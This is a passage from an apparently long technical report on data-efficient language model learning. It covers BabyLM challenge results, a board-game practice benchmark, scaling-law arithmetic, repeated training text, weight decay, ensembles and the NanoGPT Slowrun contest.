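Patel and Byrnes both reply that the amount of sensory information can't be what matters, because people born blind are as intelligent as anyone else. By Byrnes's rough estimate, vision supplies more than 99% of the information that reaches the brain, and vision and hearing together supply more than 99.5%. Losing nearly all of this information affects tasks that need sight but leaves general ability intact. Patel adds that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words, which widens the gap in text further.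 Byrnes also points out that current models train on images as well as text, so a fair comparison would include those images in the model's data.

This is a strong objection to explaining the gap by the quantity of sensory data, but it doesn't show that the senses are unnecessary. If vision supplies 300 terabytes and that is 99% of the total, the other senses supply about 3 terabytes, which is still tens of thousands of times the information in a hundred million words. A blind child can also pick up a blender, press the button and ask what it is for.

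Deafblind people are a harder test because they depend mainly on touch. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months and later wrote several books. But she had those early months of sight and hearing, and a teacher later spent years spelling words into her hand. Her case suggests that a person can learn to write well with very little sight or sound, given a great deal of interaction with someone who responds, which a model doesn't get in pretraining.

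#### What remains after the corrections

Those who call the comparison unfair generally accept that better algorithms would still help. The clearest evidence comes from games. EfficientZero V2, a program from 2024, learns to predict how a game will develop and practises on simulated moves as well as real ones. After about two hours of play per game, it beat the human reference score on 15 of 26 Atari games. It failed badly on others, scoring 100 in *Private Eye* against nearly 70,000 for people. Deep learning can therefore be sample-efficient when researchers design for it, at least in small worlds with frequent rewards. The program uses more computation per move to achieve this, and nobody has shown that the same approach works for general writing.

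### Learning a board game in ten attempts

Patel's claim that pretrained models are slow to learn anything further is easier to test than claims about evolution. Epoch AI tested it with Earthborne Rangers, a card-based adventure game obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it. In the test, described in *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a model gets the rules and plays the opening part of the game ten times. The first eight games are practice, and the model's score is the number of objectives, out of 21, that it completes in the better of the last two. The model's parameters stay the same throughout. When the record of play gets too long, a summary replaces it, and the model can keep specific lessons only by writing notes.

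The first results supported Patel. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) found no improvement even over 30 games. Models kept losing cards they could have protected. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 such cards a round, compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. The models also tried few different decks. Giving them an experienced player's advice added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, although a more detailed guide later helped more.

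Epoch AI then compared scores after ten games with scores from separate runs of only two games, to distinguish learning from initial skill. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from the extra practice in one setting, and other leading models had gained two or three. More recently, Ou reported in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten games.

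Epoch AI recruited only 15 people, through its staff's personal and professional networks, and 13 finished. It measured their improvement as the difference between their first two games and their last two. The participants knew the first games didn't count, so they may have held back in them, which would exaggerate how much they learned. Outside auditors also criticised the note-taking arrangements for holding models back. Both problems would make models look worse compared with people than they are.

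A second test supports the same conclusion. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games with no instructions, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved them in fewer actions than the human baseline. The result depends heavily on the software around the model. According to the programmer Simon Willison, Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's software, which preserves the model's earlier reasoning, and 62.7% with the standard version.

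These results are evidence that pretrained models can learn from a little experience. They are not evidence about how much text a model needs in pretraining, because every model tested had already been pretrained. They also don't show that a model can keep a new skill without its notes.

The closest equivalent in writing is to give a model a few reviews in its prompt and have it draft another. This is probably easier than learning the board game, because the examples show the length, tone and usual contents of a review, while a player has to discover what works by trial and error. But a player can see clearly when a plan has failed, and a model gets no such signal when it writes a dull review.

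### Where the explanations make different predictions

The disagreement about how people learn depends partly on what a model can learn from human-scale text, about as many words as a person encounters while growing up. If people have a better learning method, current models given that much text should fall well short of a teenager, however carefully researchers train them. If the senses explain the difference, adding pictures or video to the same text should close much of the gap.

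If the gap is a matter of cost, developers should be able to get by with far less text once it becomes scarce, by using larger models, repeated passes over the same text, or more computing power. Patel expects these savings to run out long before models can learn from as little text as a person does.

The explanations also differ on how much domain text a model needs after pretraining. If priors account for most of the difference between models and people, a handful of reviews should be enough. Patel's account of the expert-data industry suggests that each new kind of writing could take thousands of examples.

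Fluent writing may not show understanding. Some people think text alone can't convey meaning, so a model can write a convincing review of a blender without knowing what a blender is. If they are right, the model and the person have learned different things, and the ratio between their word counts doesn't measure how efficiently either of them learned.

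## What models learn from as many words as a child hears

Every year since 2023, the BabyLM Challenge has tested how much language models can learn from roughly as many words as a child hears. Its Strict track allows up to 100 million words of training text, and its Strict-Small track allows up to 10 million.

The organisers supply a corpus, but entrants may use their own instead. The larger version contains 29 million words of talk with young children, 26 million of children's stories, 20 million of film subtitles, 15 million of simplified Wikipedia, 8 million of British conversation and 1 million of other dialogue, according to *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025). It contains no product reviews. According to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), models trained on this text sometimes produced hate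 speech, so the organisers cleaned it for the 2026 round.

The organisers introduced the ten-epoch limit in 2025. In the previous round, models trained for more epochs had scored higher, which favoured groups with more computers. The organisers also thought that hundreds of repetitions were too unlike childhood. Under the limit, a model in Strict-Small can see up to 100 million words, counting repetitions.

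### How the tests work

Most of the standard tests compare the probabilities a model gives to two or more pieces of text, and none of them requires the model to write anything.

The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in a pair differ in one point of grammar, and only one is correct. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* gives the example of "Mary likes her bike" and "Mary like her bike". The testing program adds up the model's loss over each sentence, and the model gets the pair right if the correct sentence has the lower total. With invented losses in bits:

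| Sentence | Mary | likes / like | her | bike | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary likes her bike | 12 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 30 |
| Mary like her bike | 12 | 11 | 5 | 6 | 34 |

A difference of four bits means the model assigns the correct sentence 16 times the probability of the incorrect one. The model gets the pair right, as it would if the difference were only a tenth of a bit. Guessing scores 50%. Individual people agreed with the official answers about 90% of the time, and the pooled judgements of 20 people agreed 96%.

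EWoK tests a model's basic knowledge of the world by changing the context before a sentence. In an invented example, the model should give "The blender starts" a higher probability after "Ana plugs in the blender and presses the button" than after "Ana unplugs the blender and presses the button". Guessing scores 50% here too.

The entity tracking test describes objects being moved in and out of numbered boxes, then gives five possible answers for what one box now contains. Random guessing scores 20%, but a model can score lower because some of the wrong answers list what the box used to contain. A reviewer who writes in the second sentence that a blender went back to the shop needs the same ability to remember this at the end of the review.

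Other tests involve fine-tuning the model on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Since 2025, a separate score has measured how human-like the model is, for example by checking whether people read more slowly at words to which the model assigns a low probability.

### Winners, baselines and people

Charpentier and colleagues report these scores for the 2025 round. The language score averages tests with different guessing rates, so it is useful only for comparing models.

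| Training text | Model | Role | Language score | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million words | GPT-BERT | Baseline | 63.0 | 18.5 |
| | Simple Diffusion | Winner, language | 58.4 | 12.6 |
| | GPT-2 | Baseline | 55.4 | 17.1 |
| | CLASS-IT | Winner, human-likeness | 52.9 | 20.4 |
| 10 million words | AMLM-Hard-Decay | Winner, language | 58.3 | 8.4 |
| | GPT-BERT | Baseline | 57.3 | 9.5 |
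| | MoEP | Winner, human-likeness | 53.2 | 31.5 |
| | GPT-2 | Baseline | 49.1 | 19.8 |

GPT-BERT had won the year before, and the organisers retrained it under the new exposure limit as a baseline. No entry in the 100-million-word track matched its language score. In the smaller track, the winner beat it by one point.

Training on ten times as much text raised both baselines by about six points. The choice of model mattered slightly more, since GPT-BERT did better with 10 million words than GPT-2 did with 100 million. GPT-2 is trained only to predict the next token, while GPT-BERT is also trained to fill in blanks using the words on both sides. A likely reason this helps is that each pass through the corpus blanks out different words, so the model has new blanks to fill in sentences it has already processed.

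The 2025 winners used variations of the same idea. AMLM-Hard-Decay more often blanks out the words that are hardest for it to predict, and Simple Diffusion learns to restore text with many words blanked out. The most popular approach, ordering the training text from easy to hard, gave no consistent benefit. Selecting text based on the model's own uncertainty worked better. In the two text-only tracks, scores were not strongly related to the amount of computing power used.

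Models that fill in blanks are less suited to writing because they use the words that come next, which a writer doesn't have yet. But GPT-BERT can also work from left to right. The best version tested that way, trained on 100 million words, scored 60.2, still almost five points above GPT-2.

Some of the 2025 entries scored nearly as well on BLiMP as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on thousands of times as much text, but they scored below both that model and people on the fine-tuning tests. BLiMP therefore doesn't measure most of what the extra text adds.

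The 2026 scores come from a public leaderboard and are separate from the contest's awards. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, describe the model that led Strict-Small on 8 September. Qiushi Engine, an automated research system at Zhejiang University, had developed it, including the literature search and the experiments. Its overall score was 42.25, against 41.80 for the best model from anyone else. (The 2026 total weights the tests differently, so it isn't comparable with the 2025 figures.)

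Scores on the separate tests are more informative. The ten leading models that Yang and colleagues compare scored between 67% and 73% on BLiMP and between 17% and 29% on entity tracking. On a test of everyday physical sense, they scored between 36% and 41%, where guessing would score 37.5%. Results are similar with 100 million words. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) gives 80.75% as the leaderboard's best English BLiMP score in early May. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) gives 59.54% as the best EWoK score it found there, less than ten points above guessing.

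### Why grammar comes first

The retrospective collects BLiMP scores from several studies, which show how early most of the grammar arrives.

| Model | 1 million words | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniBERTa | 59% | 73% | 80% |
| ELC-BERT | not reported | 80% | 85% |
| GPT-2 | not reported | 66% | 75% |

MiniBERTa's score rose 14 points with the first tenfold increase in training text and seven with the second. GPT-BERT has the best score with 100 million words, 86%, which is close to an individual person's. That score and ELC-BERT's come from the first two rounds, when entrants could train on the same text as many times as they liked.

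Grammar probably comes early because nearly every sentence provides practice in it. A corpus this size contains millions of examples of verbs agreeing with their subjects, but may mention that blenders have blades only a handful of times. Yang and colleagues point to another obstacle, which affects coherence. If a text says that someone moved a key from a drawer to a box, later words about the key are often predictable from their immediate neighbours, so training does little to teach the model to look back for the key's location. Qiushi Engine's last improvement was to hide more of the neighbouring words, which forces the model to use earlier text and raised the overall score by 0.23 points.

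What a model learns also depends on the kind of text. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) compared models trained on 10 million words of the BabyLM corpus, which includes conversation and stories, with models trained on as many words of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The BabyLM models scored seven or eight points higher on BLiMP, a grammar test, but 17 to 22 points lower on entity tracking, which tests how well a model keeps track of the things a text mentions.

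A single entity-tracking result may be unreliable, though. In the same study, two versions of one small model trained on the same text scored 16% and 27%, and they differed only in whether the model also learned from larger models' predictions. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) treats both entity tracking and EWoK as secondary evidence because they appear noisier than BLiMP.

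#### The grammar that models don't learn

BLiMP covers common grammar, and models do much worse on constructions that children rarely hear but still master. To turn "Mary who doesn't like her car does like her bike" into a question, an English speaker moves the main verb's "does" to the front: "Does Mary who doesn't like her car like her bike?" A learner who moved the first auxiliary would say "Doesn't Mary who like her car does like her bike?" A transformer trained on 9.6 million words from CHILDES, an archive of conversations with children, preferred the correct rule in only 26% of cases.

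On PoSH-Bench, a 2026 test of several such constructions, GPT-2 scored 65% after training on 10 million words and 69% after 50 million. It did barely better than guessing on forming questions, regardless of how much text it was trained on.

Linguists have argued since the 1960s that children hear too little evidence to work out these rules, and so must be born with some of them. Some researchers reply that language models refute this by learning grammar without built-in rules. The retrospective rejects that reply, because the models that succeed were trained on far more words than any child hears. It also states that the failure of small models doesn't prove the rules are innate, because a different general-purpose learner might succeed.

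Its other criticism is that nobody has agreed on what a realistic corpus is. Only about 10% of the training data for the second round's winning model was speech to children, and the third round's winner in the 10-million-word track used none. Two GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words each, one from CHILDES and the other from Wikipedia, both scored 61% on BLiMP. According to the retrospective, results like this suggest that children and models learn by different computations, since speech to children should help a model that learns as children do.

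This inference is weaker than the rest of the argument. On PoSH-Bench, which targets the disputed constructions, GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored 65% when the text was mostly speech and 49% when it was Wikipedia. The equal BLiMP scores may only mean that any ordinary English contains enough examples of common grammar to learn from.

### Training on what one child heard

BabyLM's corpus mixes sources in proportions that no single child would encounter. Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, used transcripts of videos that children aged 6 to 36 months recorded at home with wearable cameras. They trained separate models on the speech from each of 20 English-speaking families, then others on mixtures of families and on all 20 together. Each experiment used two model designs in two sizes, with five runs of each. To keep the tests fair, they removed every question containing a word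 that was not in the transcripts.

The results below are for the larger GPT-2. Zorro is a grammar test like BLiMP, but limited to words common in speech to children. Word similarity is the correlation between the model's and people's ratings of how alike two words are. COMPS tests whether the model infers that a new kind of thing shares the properties of its category.

| Training text | Tokens | Zorro | Word similarity | COMPS | EWoK |
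|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the single families | 142,000 | 55.2% | 0.05 | 50.1% | 50.2% |
| Largest family | 726,000 | 58.1% | 0.04 | 50.2% | 50.1% |
| All 20 families | 2.8 million | 67.1% | 0.15 | 50.5% | 50.1% |

The models' grammar improved steadily with more text, their knowledge of word meanings improved a little, and their knowledge of the world didn't improve. Models trained on similar amounts of talk from different families scored several points apart, so the number of words alone doesn't determine how much a model can learn from them.

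Feng and colleagues then trained the same designs on TinyDialogues, a set of conversations between children and carers that GPT-4 wrote. As the training text grew from 10 to 200 million tokens, each doubling added about the same number of points to scores on all four tests. In 12 of 16 comparisons, the trend differed significantly from the one for models trained on real families' speech. Feng and colleagues suggest that the invented dialogues cover a wider range of subjects than talk at home does.

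That may be right, but the largest set of real transcripts has 2.8 million tokens and the smallest set of invented ones has 10 million, so the experiment never compares the two at the same size. Knowledge of the world might need more than 2.8 million tokens to appear, whether the transcripts are real or invented. At Frank's estimated rate of 561,000 words a month, all 20 families together provide only four or five months of one child's input. *Baby Scale* is good evidence that grammar begins to appear within months' worth of text, but it can't show what a model would learn from the full 12 years.

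### Adding pictures and feedback

BabyLM also had a track that tested whether pictures help. The limit was still 100 million words, and half the words in the organisers' corpus were captions for 2.9 million images. The results were poor. The only entry in 2025, BitMar, scored 49.0 on language, while the organisers' own image-and-text model scored 55.8 and GPT-BERT, which had no pictures, scored 63.0. No entry beat the organisers' image-and-text models in 2024 either.

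This counts against the idea that adding pictures to text is enough, but it is a weak test of how the senses help a child learn language. The captions replaced ordinary text, which may be why grammar suffered. One 2025 team recovered part of the loss by averaging its image model's parameters with those of a text-only model. The organisers also supplied the images as lists of numbers already computed by another program, which may have limited what a model could learn from them. A captioned photograph of a kitchen is also much less informative than watching someone put the lid on a blender and press the button.

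The 2025 round also had an interaction track, in which a larger model could respond to what the small one wrote. In the organisers' baseline, the small model continued a passage, a Llama model corrected the continuation, and the small model trained on the correction. In the winning entry, BLM, the small model finished a story, and Llama scored the ending for readability, coherence and creativity. The scores then served as rewards in further training.

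BLM scored 54.4 for language, below the 55.4 that GPT-2 scored without a teacher, and no entry in this track beat the best text-only models. The stories improved much more. Charpentier and colleagues report that less than a million tokens of this practice brought gains comparable to those from training on 100 million tokens, especially in entity tracking and story coherence. Similar training by other teams made dialogue replies more relevant but didn't change grammar scores. Feedback seems to help with the skills that small models learn late from text alone. But the teacher was trained on trillions of words, so these results don't show that a human amount of text is enough. Choshen and colleagues report that the organisers merged both tracks into the main ones in 2026, partly because so few people had entered.

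### Two million stories for small children

A much smaller model can write well if its subject is narrow. *TinyStories* (2023), by Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li at Microsoft Research, is the clearest demonstration. At the time, models with around 125 million parameters, such as GPT-Neo, could rarely write more than a few words of a coherent story, even after training on hundreds of billions of tokens. Eldan and Li suspected that the training data covered too many subjects for models of that size.

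They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write about two million short stories using only words that a three- or four-year-old would understand. Without variation in the requests, the models would have written much the same story over and over, so each request included a verb, a noun and an adjective picked at random from a list of about 1,500 words. Some also asked for a feature such as dialogue or a bad ending.

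Eldan and Li trained models with about one million to tens of millions of parameters on these stories. They wrote the beginnings of about 50 stories and had each model finish them. GPT-4 graded the endings separately for grammar, creativity and consistency with the beginning. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters wrote several paragraphs of fluent and mostly consistent story. As the models grew, grammar levelled off first, while consistency needed a larger model and creativity a larger one still. The BabyLM results show the same order, although Eldan and Li varied the size of the model rather than the amount of text.

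The corpus is small for a language model, but its two million stories come to roughly 350 million words, more than three times BabyLM's upper limit. More importantly, GPT-4 had already learned English from a vast amount of text, and it wrote the stories in a simplified and unusually tidy form of the language. GPT-4 also graded the models' stories, and may have favoured those that resembled its own.

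Later attempts to use artificial text to teach models general English have had mixed results. *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) reports that one BabyLM team got worse scores overall after adding artificial bedtime stories to its training text, as did another after adding artificial questions to children. Charpentier and colleagues found that recombining pieces of the existing corpus helped when about half of the training text was artificial, but scores fell when artificial text dominated.

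Edman and Fraser had more success by having a larger model rewrite real text. The model condensed the BabyLM corpus, removing the "uh" and "you know" of transcribed speech, and translated the result into Dutch and Chinese. This raised their average score over the three languages from 45.8 to 48.5. Their final model ranked first in the 2026 multilingual track when they submitted it. They had already gained more than twice as much, from 39.5 to 45.8, by joining short fragments into longer passages, which doesn't require a larger model.

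These results are compatible because the tests differed. Eldan and Li tested their models on the kind of story the models had trained on, while BabyLM tests English in general. Training on narrow text prepares a model very well to write more of the same, but poorly for anything else.

### What this means for reviews

A model trained on 100 million words of general English could probably write grammatical sentences about a blender. But it would have learned very little about blenders, and it might write that the motor had burned out, then describe the blender running two sentences later.

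It would also have trouble judging what to mention. A 2025 study that Charpentier and colleagues chose for an award tested models on the unwritten rules of conversation, such as being truthful and keeping to the point. Models trained on 100 million words did better than models trained on 10 million, but all of them did worse than children. They fell furthest short in giving the right amount of information, which is much of what makes a review useful.

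The model also couldn't learn the form from a few examples, as a person does. The BabyLM organisers tried replacing their fine-tuning tests with examples in the prompt, and concluded that models of this kind have too little data for reliable in-context learning. They cite earlier research in which the necessary circuits appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That range comes from ordinary training runs and may not be a fixed threshold, but it is more than the BabyLM rules allow. Three sample reviews would therefore help such a model little unless someone fine-tuned it on them, and three is very few for fine-tuning.

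None of these experiments tested review writing, and no one appears to have published such a test at this scale. It would be easy to run, because a hundredth of the 2017 model's reviews plus about 35 million words of general English would fit within the BabyLM limit. *TinyStories* gives some reason to expect fluent results, but reviews cover far more subjects than stories for three-year-olds, and no large model has simplified them. The 2017 model was trained on all the reviews and still didn't always stay on one product, though a modern transformer might do better with the same text.

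## Whether size, repetition and computing power can replace text

A developer who runs short of text can train a larger model, repeat the same text more times, or train several models and combine their predictions. All of these take more computing power. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year the text on the web grows by 3% while the computing power spent on pretraining quadruples. Experiments on small, fixed collections of text give some idea of how far computing power can replace text.

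### What unlimited parameters would save

Patel's claim that even unlimited parameters would reduce the text needed only about tenfold comes from a scaling law. The best-known one is from a 2022 paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, and takes its name from Chinchilla, a model they trained according to it:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants that researchers fit to their training runs. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited text, because some details are unpredictable, such as whether the next reviewer bought a blender or a toaster. A/N^a is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from having too little text.

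In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed the data from a graph in the 2022 paper and found that the published constants fitted the data poorly. Their corrected constants give a different balance between model size and amount of text. Losses are in nats per token.

| Constants | E | A | a | B | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
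| Corrected, 2024 | 1.82 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2,085.4 | 0.366 |

With the corrected values, halving the extra loss from too little text takes 6.7 times as much text.

The saving from unlimited parameters follows from the formula in a few steps. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. At the best split, adding 1% to N must help exactly as much as adding 1% to D, since otherwise it would pay to shift some of the budget. Adding 1% to N removes about a% of the size term, and adding 1% to D removes about b% of the text term. At the best split, therefore:

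aA/N^a = bB/D^b

This makes the size term b/a times as large as the text term, so the two together come to (1 + b/a) × B/D^b. Unlimited parameters would remove the size term completely. The text term could then grow by a factor of 1 + b/a before the loss was back where it started. Because the text term is proportional to 1/D^b, the amount of text could shrink by a factor of:

(1 + b/a)^(1/b)

That is 8.5 with the original constants and 7.1 with the corrected ones, so Patel's "about 10" is slightly generous.

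Unlimited parameters would save more text for a model that is too small for the amount of text it was trained on. For the largest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, the corrected law gives 0.044 nats of extra loss from limited size and 0.031 from limited text. Unlimited parameters would therefore reduce the text it needs by a factor of 11. The smallest version has 8 billion parameters and trained on about as much text. Its size term is 0.173, and the reduction would be a factor of about 170. Developers deliberately train small models on this much text because small models are cheaper to run. Part of the gap between such a model and a person therefore comes from a choice about running costs, and a larger model would close that part without any new method.

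### How often a model can reuse the same text

The Chinchilla law describes models that go through their text once. Someone with 100 million tokens and a lot of computing power has to repeat them, and in 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured what repeated text is worth. Up to four epochs turned out to be nearly as good as new text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that went through 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that had trained on 178 billion different tokens. Beyond that, each pass added less than the one before. If a corpus has U different tokens and a model goes through it R times, their formula gives the equivalent amount of new text as:

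U × (1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/15.4)))

Training a model for four epochs on the same text is worth as much as training it once on 3.7 times as much unique text. Sixteen epochs are worth 10.6 times as much, and no number of epochs is worth more than 16.4 times.

This formula wrongly implies that another pass over the text always helps at least a little. When Kim and colleagues trained a model with 300 million parameters repeatedly on 200 million tokens of web text, the loss on new text began to rise after enough epochs. Ten times as many parameters lowered the loss by less than 0.1 nats, even with the number of epochs adjusted for each size, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Kim and colleagues point out that the 2023 team knew of the discrepancy and left out most of its overfitted runs when fitting the formula.

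Overfitting raises the loss on new text because probabilities have to add up to one. Suppose a small corpus contains the sentence "The blender died after a week" and a model trains on it fifty times. The model can lower its training loss by giving "week" a probability close to one after those words, but it must take that probability from "month" and "day". When a new reviewer writes "month", the loss is much higher than after a single pass. A larger model has more room to store such sentences, so it overfits sooner.

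Newer scaling laws include this effect. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, give a version that Lovelace and colleagues proposed earlier the same year:

L = E + A/N^a + B/(UR)^b + P(R − 1)^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ

The first three terms are the Chinchilla law, with U × R as the total number of tokens processed. The last term is a penalty for overfitting, with four more constants (P, δ, γ and κ). It is zero for a single pass, grows with the number of epochs and model size, and shrinks as the corpus gets larger. For repeated text, this penalty makes the predicted loss rise without limit as N grows, so the calculation of what unlimited parameters would save no longer works.

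A second problem with the calculation is that the Chinchilla law adds the effects of size and text separately. Cutting the text from 400 million tokens to 100 million should then raise every model's loss by the same amount, whatever its size. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes on four amounts of text, with settings tuned to prevent overfitting, and found that loss rose more for larger models. Their formula, SoftQ, treats size and text as a soft bottleneck. Roughly speaking, a model can learn something only if it has both the room for it and enough examples, so whichever is scarcer limits the result. SoftQ has five constants, as the Chinchilla law does, but it was a better fit both to their runs and to those published by Kim and colleagues.

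If SoftQ is right, extra parameters help less when text is scarce, and unlimited parameters would cut the text needed by less than the factor of about seven that the Chinchilla law implies. But the law leaves out repetition and any better way of training on a small corpus, which could make the total reduction larger. A better estimate requires experiments that train large models on little text.

### Keeping a large model from memorising

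Kim and colleagues got large models to work on their 200 million tokens mainly by raising weight decay, a setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. Training keeps strengthening a parameter that helps with many different sentences, but it strengthens one that only helps to reproduce a particular review just once per epoch, and that parameter shrinks in between. Developers usually set weight decay to 0.1, a value many of them copied from GPT-3. Kim and colleagues found that 3.2 worked best for their largest models.

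At the highest learning rate that Kim and colleagues used for their model with 1.4 billion parameters, their weight decay shrinks a parameter that gets no other adjustment by 0.32% at each step, which halves it in about 220 steps. With the usual weight decay, halving it would take about 6,900 steps.

Larger models consistently did better when weight decay, learning rate and epochs were tuned for each size. The loss closely followed the formula 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, where N is the number of parameters in billions. The exponent is about three times the one in the Chinchilla law, and doubling the model's size roughly halves the gap between its loss and the limit of 3.43. That gap is about 0.17 nats for a model with 300 million parameters and less than 0.04 for one with 1.4 billion. By this estimate, making a single model still larger would gain almost nothing. However, the formula is based on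 only four model sizes, all far smaller than the trillions of parameters Gwern has in mind.

The best weight decay also depends on the model's size, the amount of text and the number of epochs. Baron and colleagues tuned it for 110 combinations of the three and fitted a rule to the results. Under this rule, weight decay should go up by 58% when the number of epochs doubles and by 32% when the model doubles in size, and should go down by 45% when the amount of text doubles. Earlier researchers had kept it constant, which explains some of their worst results. With one earlier recipe, the predicted loss on 100 million tokens was lowest at a moderate amount of computing power and rose when more was used.

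Hiding some of the input is another way to prevent memorising. Models that fill in blanks did better than GPT-2 in the BabyLM contest. Xu and colleagues compared the two approaches on 100 million tokens of web text. With the usual weight decay, a model trained to restore blanked-out words had a loss of 3.60, and an ordinary model had a loss of 3.88. With much stronger weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42. (The figures for the model that restores words are upper limits, so its true losses may be lower.) Much of the advantage of filling in blanks therefore seems to come from preventing overfitting, which stronger weight decay can also do. Preventing overfitting may be part of the reason GPT-BERT did so well in BabyLM.

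Some of the advantage remains, though. Xu and colleagues also trained ordinary models to predict the next token from text with random words missing, alongside their normal training. A model that can't rely on every word of a remembered sentence has to use more general clues. The loss fell for all five model sizes, by 0.006 nats for the smallest and 0.03 for the largest. They estimate that training on about 1.3 times as much text would have the same effect.

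### Averaging several models

The largest reductions so far in the text needed come from ensembles, groups of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged. Suppose one model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/4 and another gives it 1/64. Their losses are 2 bits and 6 bits, or 4 bits on average. The average of the two probabilities is 17/128, which has a loss of 2.9 bits. A confident mistake adds a lot to the loss, and averaging reduces this effect. If the models make different mistakes, the ensemble can have a lower loss than even its best member.

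Models trained on the same text make different mistakes if they start from different random parameters or go through the text in a different order. Kim and colleagues cite Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li's theory that text contains several clues to the same answer and each model tends to learn only some of them. One model might recognise a complaint mainly from words about broken parts, and another from words about refunds, so an ensemble of the two would use both kinds of clue.

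In the experiments on 200 million tokens, three models with 300 million parameters each, used together, reached a lower loss than the estimated floor for a single model of any size. Kim and colleagues estimated a floor of 3.34 for an unlimited number of these models together, compared with 3.43 for a single model. Training each model for more epochs with less weight decay lowered the estimate for the group to 3.27. These settings overfit each model slightly, which is bad for a model on its own but seems to make the models differ more.

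The best recipe used larger models and combined more of them. Kim and colleagues estimate that ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much text to match this recipe, even with unlimited computing power. The figure compares two extrapolations, since nobody can train infinitely many models of infinite size, but the finite ensembles the team trained show that a large part of the gain is real.

An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much computation to run as one of them. Distillation avoids most of this extra computation by training a single new model, the student, to reproduce the ensemble's predictions. A student the size of one member kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement, and its loss was below the 3.43 floor for ordinary training.

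A student model can learn more from a teacher model than from the text the teacher learned from, because the text shows only one word at each point. If a review says "The blender died", ordinary training raises the probability of "died" and lowers that of "broke" just as it lowers that of "purple". A teacher might give "died" 30%, "broke" 20% and "purple" almost nothing, so the student learns from a single sentence that "broke" would also have made sense. Kim and colleagues found that even a teacher of the same size lowers the student's loss.

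#### The Slowrun

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) turned this kind of research into a public contest. Entrants get 100 million tokens of web text, or about 75 million words, which is close to what a child hears by the age of 12. The lowest loss on held-out text wins. In the unlimited track, entrants can use almost as much computing power as they like.

| Date in 2026 | Main change | Loss |
|---|---|---|
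| 26 February | One model with 2.7 billion parameters and strong weight decay | 3.402 |
| 27 February | Eight such models, averaged | 3.264 |
| 5 March | Improved model design and longer training | 3.166 |
| 7 March | Each model also learns from the previous one's predictions | 3.126 |
| 19 March | Larger models that run some of their layers several times | 3.045 |
| 31 March | Twenty models, averaging probabilities directly | 3.024 |
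| 23 April | More models and several smaller changes | 3.001 |

On 19 March, within a month of the contest's start, Q Labs announced that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total had matched what an ordinary model would achieve with a billion tokens, using a tenth of the text. This saving requires a great deal of computing. At the price the organisers give for the first entry, about $12 for 47 minutes on one machine, the April record cost around $4,200.

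Entrants also made progress with limited computing power. In a separate track that limits each run to an hour on one machine, they lowered the loss from 3.402 to 3.195 in two months. Some of the changes were simple, such as shuffling the text before every epoch, which alone lowered the loss by 0.026.

*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) describes the organisers' own method, which goes further by avoiding the need to train every member of the ensemble from scratch. The method raises and lowers the learning rate in two-epoch cycles and saves a copy of the model at the end of each. The high learning rate moves the parameters far enough that the next copy makes different mistakes, and the low rate lets the model settle before it is saved. Each copy also learns from the previous copy's predictions. The method then uses a small amount of held-out text to decide how much weight to give each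 copy's predictions. Some copies that predict poorly on their own get a high weight because they are right where others are wrong.

The baseline was eight models trained separately for 32 epochs each, or 256 epochs in total, which already gave a tenfold saving in text. The new method reached the same loss after about 56 epochs. Its saving was 12-fold with 256 epochs and 12.9-fold with 960. Nearly four times the computing power therefore increased the saving only slightly, which suggests that this method is close to its limit on 100 million tokens.

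These factors can't be multiplied by Stanford's 5.17, because the two groups used many of the same techniques and measured against different baselines. Kim and colleagues compared their recipe with ordinary training that could already use repetition and larger models, while Q Labs compared theirs with an ordinary model trained on its text once.

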